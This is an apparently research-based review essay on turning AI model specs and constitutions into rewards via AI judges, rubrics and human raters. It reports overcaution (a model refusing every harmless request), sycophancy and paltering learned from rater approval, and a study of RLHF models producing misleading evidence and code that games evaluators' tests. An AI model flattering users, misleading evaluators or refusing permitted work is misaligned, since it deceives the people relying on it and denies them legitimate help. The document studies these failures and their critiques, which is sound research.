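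Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also studied five OpenAI models separately, since OpenAI trains all of them to follow its Model Spec. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the full 2025 text of the spec and marked each response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if most of the judges marked it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they disagreed least.

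Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of faults in the document. If five models try different answers and none complies, there may be no compliant answer. But difficult requests could also cause both the disagreement and the failures. All five models passed in 76 per cent of a random sample of scenarios, but in only 18 per cent of a sample where they disagreed strongly, so failures by individual models were much more common there too. We can't tell from the failure rates alone whether the document is flawed or OpenAI trained the models imperfectly on a sound one.

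Some requests are for information that could serve legitimate research or cause harm. Refusing them violates the Spec's principle of assuming good intentions, while answering may violate the safety rules. The Spec does not list these particular risks, so the conflict remains open. In another case, a user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model emphasized fairness and another emphasized the market, and the judges found that both had broken the rule to "assume an objective point of view". The rule does not specify what an objective view of fair pricing would be.

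Some gaps do not show up as disagreement between models. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the Spec allows arguments from any point on a spectrum of opinion and includes an example in which the assistant writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Whether they are right depends on how broadly OpenAI meant the tobacco example to apply.

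The Spec also does not always say which of two compliant responses is better. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, all the models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every response. This may be good enough for checking finished models, but in training, a rater or reward model has to rank two acceptable answers. If the Spec does not rank them, the rater or reward model must use some other basis.

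### What disagreement between judges can and cannot reveal

The three judges often disagreed about compliance. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 72 per cent of responses on average. That figure sounds better than it is, because judges who flagged responses at random at these rates would still agree about 52 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

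$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e} \approx \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

$\bar P$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The three judges had a kappa of about 0.4, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

The disagreement that kappa measures could come from careless judges or from unclear text. Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and concluded that most came from differences in interpretation. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one that contained no false statements. o3 judged this compliant, but Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed on the grounds that omitting well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. The software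 owner's request raises a similar problem, since "customers cut their costs by 30 per cent" misleads mainly by omission.

Such a dispute identifies a passage that OpenAI needs to clarify, but it doesn't reveal which reading OpenAI intended. OpenAI should add a sentence saying either that accuracy covers omissions or that parents may choose the topics, whichever it meant. A majority vote among judges would select one of these readings without input from anyone who knows the intent, and a model trained on the verdicts would learn that reading as though the Spec had stated it.

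### From a list of principles to a decision

Even clear principles leave the judge to decide how to weigh them. Suppose the guidelines for the owner's request contain three criteria: follow the user's wording, leave out caveats when the user asks, and do not mislead readers. If the criteria count equally, the blunt claim beats the pilot sentence two to one, but it loses if honesty comes first. Equal weighting also counts much the same consideration twice, because the first two criteria overlap.

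Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this choice matters. They had language models infer principles from three public datasets of preferences between chatbot responses, then applied the same principles in different ways. In one method, a language model read the whole list and picked the better response. In another, a model applied each principle separately and the majority vote decided. Averaged over 18 combinations of dataset and model, the two methods agreed on 73 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices.

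The team then improved the principles by discarding those that rarely applied or predicted choices poorly, and by having a model rewrite borderline ones using examples where they had worked and failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78 per cent, although each figure has a margin of error of about four points. With the original principles, the language model correctly predicted 64.5 per cent of the recorded preferences, compared with 60.7 per cent for the vote. With the improved principles, the gap shrank to about one point. This suggests that the language model had been using its own criteria where the original principles were vague.

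Changing the model also changed what a principle meant in practice. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73 per cent of the time. A single model agreed with itself about 81 per cent of the time when asked repeatedly, so inconsistency within each model explains only part of the disagreement between models. Improving the principles barely changed this result. A developer who switches to a new judge may therefore change which responses the principles favour, even if their wording stays the same.

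These percentages may not carry over to a company's own principles, because Clifford and colleagues worked with flat lists, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both give some guidance about what takes precedence. Such guidance has limits, because rules for weighing principles together can take far more space to write out than a ranking. A ranking of 29 principles can be written as a tree of questions with at most 59 end points, one for each way a case can come out. Clifford and colleagues prove that the tree for an exact majority vote over the same principles needs at least $2^{14}$, or 16,384, end points. A document that asks its readers to weigh many considerations together cannot list the result for every combination, so it has to supply numerical weights or rely on the judge.

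### Priorities, rules and weights

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the broad aim of making it helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above the other two when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Both orders fit the broad aim, but raters could prefer the owner's blunt claim under the first and reject it under the second. The model could therefore have done poorly in the final evaluations because the raters who labelled its training data had followed their instructions exactly.

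Two years later, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from another OpenAI team, described a case where such instructions were not detailed enough. Some raters comparing responses to people at risk of self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would have been no use to people elsewhere. The instructions had not covered the point, so the raters relied on what they knew.

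Fuller instructions alone did not solve the problem. In a later experiment, experienced raters had detailed guidelines, yet the first model trained on their labels refused every harmless request in the test set. The training data contained too few examples of refusals that were rated low because the request was harmless. A dataset can fail to teach a model one of the guidelines even when every label follows them.

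Mu and colleagues replaced the human safety labels with small yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". Rules sorted combinations of these into ideal, less good and unacceptable responses for each type of request. A language model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement was true, and the total reward was

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

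where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and the $w_i$ are weights. The team generated examples of good and bad responses, and fitted the weights so that the total reward put them in the order that the rules required, ideally with at least a point between a better response and a worse one.

In a human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97 per cent of the time and avoided needless refusals equally often. The model trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 85 per cent of the harmless requests. The new method worked well partly because its subject was narrow enough for OpenAI to state in advance what a good refusal looks like, and partly because OpenAI had a capable grader. The largest grading model judged the statements correctly 94 per cent of the time, and the smallest only 44 per cent.

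### Converting a whole constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a much broader text, using Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric. Each item defines one behaviour and includes a scoring scale, its source passage and advice for the grader. A higher score always means more of the behaviour, so "too harsh" and "too soft" feedback are separate items. Over several rounds, the team looked for missing behaviours, overlaps and unclear scoring rules. The final rubric has 329 items, about 60 per cent of them on avoiding harm and being helpful.

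A grader can't score some items from a single response. Agreement with a user may be sincere or sycophantic, and the text alone often doesn't show which. For these items, the grader compares the response with new ones written after the user's opinion is removed from the prompt, and checks whether the substance has changed.

The team then cut the list to 89 items because many behaviours rarely arose in the planned experiments or did not vary between responses. The other 240 items had no influence on the reward. That may have mattered little for the prompts in the study, but a developer who used the same 89 items to train on a wider range of requests would leave many of the constitution's concerns out of the score.

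A response's reward is the weighted sum of its rubric scores, and the team set the weights last. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of responses on the rubric and separately ranked the same responses using the constitution as a guide. The team then searched for the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

In the software owner example, the better-scoring response depends on the weights. Suppose the blunt claim scores 1.0 for fulfilling the request and 0.9 for overstating certainty, while the pilot sentence scores 0.8 and 0.1. The blunt claim gains 0.2 points on the first item and loses 0.8 on the second, so it scores higher overall if fulfilling the request has more than four times the weight of the penalty for overstatement. The constitution doesn't give a ratio, so it has to come from the judge.

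This can reverse a principle. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. The weight for sycophancy was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, as the constitution would suggest. An ordinary reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings might have contained the same error, but not as a separate, labeled weight. Here the error was a single weight with the wrong sign, so Gaebler and colleagues could correct it. They increased the penalty for sycophancy and chose the highest-scoring responses as training examples. All three trained models then became less likely to change their rating of a text when the user said they liked or disliked it.

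An omission in a rubric can help. In another experiment, the team added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender should get which job, and models trained on its scores showed little of the bias. The rubric damped the bias because its items could not easily represent the stereotypes in the labels. It would have had the same difficulty with a legitimate preference that no item covered.

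The method makes priorities explicit but does not determine what they should be. When the team raised the weight on helpfulness, the models became both more helpful and more harmful, and a person still had to decide how to balance helpfulness against harm. The experiments also used a fixed set of candidate responses, so they do not show how reliable the rubric would be if a policy could search freely for high-scoring text.

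### More detail, more agreement

If vague principles let judges disagree, developers can write more detailed ones. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested this for content moderation at the technology company Cisco. They compared one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with documents containing decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document is over 300 lines long. Six language models labelled real chatbot conversations using both versions.

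The longer definitions made the models much more consistent. With the paragraph, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in about 23 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full document, they disagreed in 0.4 per 1,000, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. Human raters gained less from the longer text. In a separate test on non-violent crime, three people with the full document failed to agree unanimously on 301 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 84 for three language models. The people often put a conversation in a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without working through the rules.

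Part of the 57-fold reduction may arise simply because fewer conversations count as harassment under the longer document, which would leave judges fewer positive cases to disagree about. Most conversations are harmless, and much of the added text consists of exclusions, for example for fiction without a real target. Positive cases were already very scarce in some categories of the sample, with as few as 16 for harassment.

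The extra detail did not remove the need for interpretation either. The strongest models still had 191 disagreements, and in a sample that Berlin and Swanda examined, the models typically cited different provisions of the same document. For example, one model might apply a rule about slurs while another applied an exception for educational material. The documents also specified a general level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models applied these words differently.

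### Agreement on the wrong answer

Agreement among judges is valuable only if they agree on the right reading. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four language models to separate regulatory conditions that a fixed procedure can check, such as whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, from those that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is "adequate". With a short set of instructions, the models failed to agree on 65 per cent of the conditions from the EU's AI Act. Rhodes then added a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples, and the figure fell to 34 per cent.

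Across the AI Act and guidance from FINRA, a US financial regulator, the longer instructions led the models to agree unanimously on 71 conditions they had disputed under the short ones. They got 41 of these right, or 58 per cent. When they had agreed under the short instructions, they had been right 89 per cent of the time, but those were probably easier cases. A fairer comparison is a majority vote on the same 71 conditions under the short instructions, which would have got 35 right, six fewer than under the longer ones. Answering "a fixed procedure will do" every time would have got 53 right.

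The choice of examples also mattered. Rhodes replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct and left the rest of the text alone. The models now reached new agreement on a partly different set of conditions, and were right about 76 per cent of them. A team that looked only at agreement would have had no reason to prefer one version to the other. (A language model supplied most of the reference answers, so the accuracy figures are approximate. The changes in agreement do not depend on them.)

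Berlin and Swanda's results are compatible with those of Rhodes because the tasks differ. Cisco's 300-line document largely defines what counts as harassment for its purposes, so the task is mainly to apply the text consistently. Rhodes asked a question whose answer did not depend on the instructions. A developer's intent is more like that answer than like Cisco's definition of harassment. Extra detail can make judgments follow the guidelines more closely without bringing the guidelines any closer to the intent. It can also lead judges to make the same errors instead of different ones, since they all learn from the same eight examples.

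Adding detail is safest when the person adding it knows the right answer to the case at hand. Whoever wrote one of Guo and Wolfe's short rubrics, for example, had already worked out what the Model Spec implied for a single prompt, and a mistake in that rubric would affect one prompt instead of thousands.

### One broad principle or many narrow ones

The alternative is to write less and trust the judge more. In 2023, when models were far weaker, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they compared it with principles written against five traits, including a stated desire for power and for self-preservation. A language model used the principles to choose the better response from each pair, and the team trained reward models on its choices. In one comparison,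 the questions and responses were the same, so any difference between the reward models came from the principles.

The broad principle did almost as well as the specific ones on most traits. It was weakest on insisting that an AI has its own identity, where its reward models preferred the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously linked to the good of humanity. The broad principle also worked only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters, while one with 52 billion did much worse.

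The team then used these reward models in reinforcement learning. With the broad principle alone, the trained model became evasive after about 250 steps and sent people to human experts instead of answering. When the reward model had also learned from human judgments of helpfulness, the trained model was about as helpful as one trained on a conventional list of principles, and nearly as harmless. The phrase "best for humanity" evidently left open how much the judge should value an ordinary useful answer.

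A broad principle relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains plenty of material about why a machine should not seek power, and a capable model can apply it without further instruction. But when people disagree about a question or have hardly discussed it, the model applies the same principle using whatever it happens to have absorbed. Kundu and colleagues list this as a significant drawback and found that specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

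Today's much stronger models should find broad principles easier to apply, but they cannot tell from ability alone which of several sensible readings a developer intended. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study were already capable enough to defend opposite readings. Narrow rules, by contrast, settle only the cases their writers foresaw, and Askell and colleagues warn that a model may generalise from a badly chosen rule to an unwanted trait. A developer can limit both risks by stating each rule's purpose alongside it. In the owner's case, a rater told only to "mark down false statements" may have no reason to reject the blunt claim, but adding "because readers will rely on them" would supply one.

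### Can any fixed text be enough?

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed statement of values, however well written, can keep a highly capable and autonomous system aligned. One of the three philosophical problems behind the argument is that facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, so no amount of preference data can show that a principle is right. Another is that values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale. If they don't, no set of weights is correct, and a principle such as "Be helpful and harmless" restates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without resolving it.

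The third problem is that AI systems change the world the principles were written for. Suppose a constitution tells an assistant to obtain the user's consent before it takes important actions. As the assistant becomes part of people's daily lives, they grow attached to it and approve things they would once have refused. The assistant has obtained consent in the sense the constitution's writers intended, but there is now a question about whether that consent is free. Spizzirri argues that fresh data gathered under the old concept of consent will not fix the problem, because the concept itself has split in two.

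Spizzirri argues that any principles added to resolve conflicts between principles would also express values, and that people would disagree about them too. Even if moral facts exist and good enough data could track them, developers would still need a way to tell whether their text reflected those facts or only the habits of the people who supplied the data.

The most practical reply is that companies revise their documents. Spizzirri agrees that this helps but regards each version as another snapshot that training optimises for until the next revision. Spizzirri argues instead for a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such a system would be harder to hold to a published standard, since its values could move away from what people want as well as towards it.

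The argument is persuasive about why text stays incomplete, but much less informative about how large the resulting divergence is. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and does not claim to have ruled out every possible fixed method. The second problem also applies more directly to the reward model, a later stage of the chain. A reward model has to give every response a number, which puts values that a document can leave unranked on one scale.

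A different response comes from law, where courts have long had to work with incomplete texts. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges. A statute becomes more definite as courts apply it to a variety of cases, and earlier decisions limit what later judges can do. When the rules and precedents don't settle a case, the judge balances the competing interests and gives reasons, which then guide others. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that lawmakers cannot foresee all the facts and have not fully decided what they want. Both handicaps also apply to people who write a constitution for AI.

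*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws two techniques from the comparison. One adds rules of interpretation, modelled on those that courts use, to the judge model's prompt. The other repeatedly rewrites principles to make them less ambiguous. Both showed promise in early tests at narrowing the range of interpretations, but as with Rhodes's instructions, the narrower range may not include the intended one.

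Most training pipelines lack the feedback that courts provide. A court publishes its reasons, and a legislature that dislikes the result can change the law. A preference pair records no reasons, so it cannot serve as a precedent in the same way, and the people who wrote the principles may never hear of the case. Berlin and Swanda's procedure is closer to the legal process. When models judge a conversation differently, an AI tool traces the difference to a passage in the category's definition and drafts a change. A person then decides whether to accept the change, and can draw on knowledge of what the category was for.

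## What human raters' choices measure

The rater has to settle whatever the guidelines leave open. The resulting label records which response the rater preferred, but not why or whether either was any good, and many rating forms have no place to mark how strong the preference was.

The label also carries no information about responses the rater never saw. If both candidates for the owner's request had left out the pilot, the rater could not have shown a preference for mentioning it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a general form of this problem, in which a model's default responses to a prompt tend to be so alike that raters with different preferences have little chance to show them. The paper's dataset therefore uses candidates chosen to differ.

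Asking raters to explain their choices is of limited help, because they may make up their reasons afterwards. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses and then justify each choice. On one trial in five, the justification page showed the rejected response as the one the participant had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, and then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The original choices may still have been sound, and some justifications did fit the response the person had picked.

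### Is there a preference to record?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no settled preference before someone asks for one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often answer differently when asked again a few months later.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer a rater gives only to complete the task. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so new wording can reverse it. A measurement artifact comes from a faulty task or a careless reading. A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, though it may still be weak.

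To tell these apart, they propose changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the answer stays the same. A developer can repeat the question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or ask about another case that involves the same value. None of these tests would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when it means "informative" in the guidelines.

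Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

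These figures support only limited conclusions. The team selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the breakdown doesn't show what share of all labels are non-attitudes. Also, few people have strong views on a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

Removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and the researchers take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will also look very consistent, so the filter may partly select strict raters. Nobody has yet shown that filtering this way produces a better reward model.

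### Three readings of a label

Suppose the raters do have stable preferences, and most of them choose the blunt claim. According to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), whether they have made a mistake depends on why the developer asked them. Raters may be extending the developer's judgment to cases its staff have no time for. They may be giving evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

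| Reading | What counts as an error | How to check for it | How to pool labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A choice the developer would not have made | Compare with the developer's own labels | Majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | A choice that gets the facts wrong, even if the developer agrees with it | Compare qualified raters with one another | Usually majority vote |
| Evidence about community standards | A pool that misrepresents the spread of opinion | Compare the pool with the population | Keep the proportions |
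| Authority | An unfair way of choosing raters or counting votes | Examine the procedure | A fair rule, perhaps majority vote |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT largely fits the extension reading. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. In early work from 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence.

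Problems arise when a pipeline mixes the readings. Dropping raters who disagree with staff is sensible if their job is to imitate staff, but it would ruin a survey of public opinion. Unclear instructions cause a similar problem. If a developer tells raters only to reward "helpful, truthful and harmless" responses, some may apply company policy, others their own standards, and others their guess at everyone else's. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree.

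Divergence at this link therefore has no definite size until someone decides whose intent counts. On the extension reading, raters make an error when they choose the blunt claim if the developer prefers the pilot sentence. If raters are giving evidence about facts, the test is whether visitors to the website would come away with a false belief, which the developer could check. A representative panel with authority could give the developer a reason to allow the blunt claim even if its staff disliked it. Ordinary paid raters lack this authority, because Coyne's authority reading requires both representative selection and the developer's consent. Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each kind of question, such as expert evidence for drug doses and a representative panel for political controversies.

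### How often raters agree

Raters agree almost perfectly on narrow questions. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do professional work, human raters who checked whether a response met one specific criterion agreed 99.8 per cent of the time.

Even experts agree much less about which piece of work they prefer overall. For *GDPval* (2025), another benchmark of professional tasks, experts compared work from their own occupation, spending an average of over an hour on each comparison, and agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 71.4 per cent, for 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts.

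An agreement rate of 71.4 per cent could arise if 83 per cent of experts favoured the same report in every pair, or if all experts agreed on 43 per cent of pairs and split evenly on the rest. In either case, three experts would be unanimous on about 57 per cent of pairs, close to the 57.8 per cent in the study, so three labels per pair cannot distinguish the two cases.

The developer also can't tell from the labels whether raters in the minority made a mistake or wanted something different. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn, but a single round of labels mixes the two. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask the same raters the same questions again. Raters who differ only through random mistakes will contradict their own earlier choices as often as they contradict each other,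 while those with settled differences will repeat their choices and still disagree with other raters.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 59 per cent where they had first called one response only slightly better. The tasks differed from those in the expert studies, but people who match their own choices only 68 per cent of the time could easily produce 71 per cent agreement without any conflict of values.

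Other evidence points to taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several raters per pair. The raters clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. The team then read samples of these pairs to look for causes:

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
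| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between raters comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters, and disagreement over a single pair can have more than one cause. If one response has 356 words and the other 53, raters may differ about the ideal length, or one of them may have skimmed the longer response. Most of the causes they identified also concern style, though disagreements about refusals come closer to a conflict of values.

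### What pooling does to disagreement

Pooling raters' choices treats random slips and real differences in the same way. Suppose each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the pilot sentence. A majority of three raters will choose it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so 98 per cent of the time. If the other 40 per cent of choices are slips, the larger group has almost certainly found the better response, but if they come from people who want something else, the majority label hides the preferences of a large minority.

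Pooled preferences can look very dependable whether or not the raters agree with one another. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and found that the two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. More labels from similar people would therefore give a similar average.

Keeping every label instead of only the majority choice preserves the 60–40 split. That suits a developer who wants to estimate the spread of opinion, but if the 40 per cent are mistakes, the reward model will understate how much better the pilot sentence is.

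### Flattering and confident answers

One error that raters can share, and that pooling therefore cannot remove, is to favour sycophantic responses, which endorse a user's view even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this preference enters the reward. They consider comparisons between a response that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters choose agreement:

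$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)}{1-P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)}\right]$$

If $B$ is positive, a reward model that fits the raters' preferences exactly will score agreement above correction on average. $B$ can be negative even when a majority of raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons, but only 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. In log-odds, the nine mild preferences add 3.6 and the strong one subtracts 4.6, so the reward favours correction overall.

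The team also used publicly available reward models to score responses that agreed with a false belief and responses that corrected it. For 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. This is indirect evidence about raters, because a reward model can add errors of its own.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this, but it would fit the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, for which OpenAI had used feedback from ChatGPT users.

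Confident language can win approval in the same way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators rate advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. On tasks unlike those used in training, models trained this way did better on every measure than models trained on immediate ratings. The owner's customers would also judge the 30 per cent claim better after a year with the product.

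### An experiment on persuasive wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes errors harder to spot. Models with about 7 billion parameters either answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. For the questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The team rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

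The team then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts. Training increased their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely improving correctness. On problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, people approved the wrong answers much more often afterwards:

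| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the models' answers after training as before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

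In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later reported serious problems with the training. The code had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out about 87 per cent of the answers. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy was around chance but did not decline during training as it had in the original. The newer model or other changes must therefore explain part of the difference.

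Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that many developers truncate text, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The critics did not repeat the human study, so its approval rates still show that people can fall for answers trained to sound right. But the rates are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that can check the source, would produce such answers.

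### The case for human labels

One advantage of human raters over a single AI judge is that their errors may have many different causes. If the errors of $n$ equally reliable raters correlate at $r$, averaging their scores leaves a fraction $r + (1-r)/n$ of one rater's error variance. That fraction is 28 per cent for ten people whose errors correlate at 0.2, and 91 per cent for ten runs of one AI judge whose errors correlate at 0.9.

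Those correlations are only illustrative, and there is little direct evidence. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people score 300 responses. Their scores correlated at 0.97 on average, while two AI judges gave scores that differed from theirs. But people who agree this closely could all be making the same mistake. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an AI rater used only three of five available labels across 50 judgments, while one human rater used four and the other used all five. But when the researchers reduced the labels to a yes-or-no question, the AI agreed with one of the people more often than the two people agreed with each other.

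This advantage does not extend to shared weaknesses, such as a taste for flattery. A developer can also lose part of the advantage by hiring only people who agree with its researchers. Their labels will be more consistent, but they will tend to have the same blind spots as the researchers.

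## AI judges applying written principles

Developers can also give the written principles to an AI judge. Its errors come from how that one model interprets the text and from habits it acquired in pretraining.

### The Constitutional AI procedure

*Constitutional AI* introduced the best-known method. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harm without human labels for harm. They used 16 short principles and a model that ordinary RLHF had made helpful but not harmless.

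The team gave this model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote another 140,335. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The team then had the model criticise each answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer based on the criticism. The team did this four times per prompt, drawing a new principle each time.

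Next, the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers from all four rounds, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to keep the new model useful. The new model already tended to give harmless answers, so reinforcement learning required less exploration.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model judged them. The judge's prompt contained the conversation, one randomly chosen principle, and the responses as options A and B. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label recorded the judge's probability for each option, so a pair could be labeled 70% to 30% rather than simply A or B.

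Finally, the team combined these 182,831 AI-labelled pairs with 135,296 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness. The team trained one reward model on the mixture and used the model's scores for reinforcement learning.

Because the principles are drawn at random, each has the same weight in training. Over many pairs, the reward model learns roughly the average of the judgments made under the 16 principles. Many of the principles were similar statements about harm in general, so that concern was counted several times.

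In one variant, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It then nearly always strongly favoured one option, and models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting every label to between 40 and 60 per cent gave better results. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 per cent preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, and a 99 per cent preference to 4.6. The limit preserves which response the judge preferred but discards most of the strength of that preference, even when one response really is far worse.

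### Where people remained, and what the method achieved

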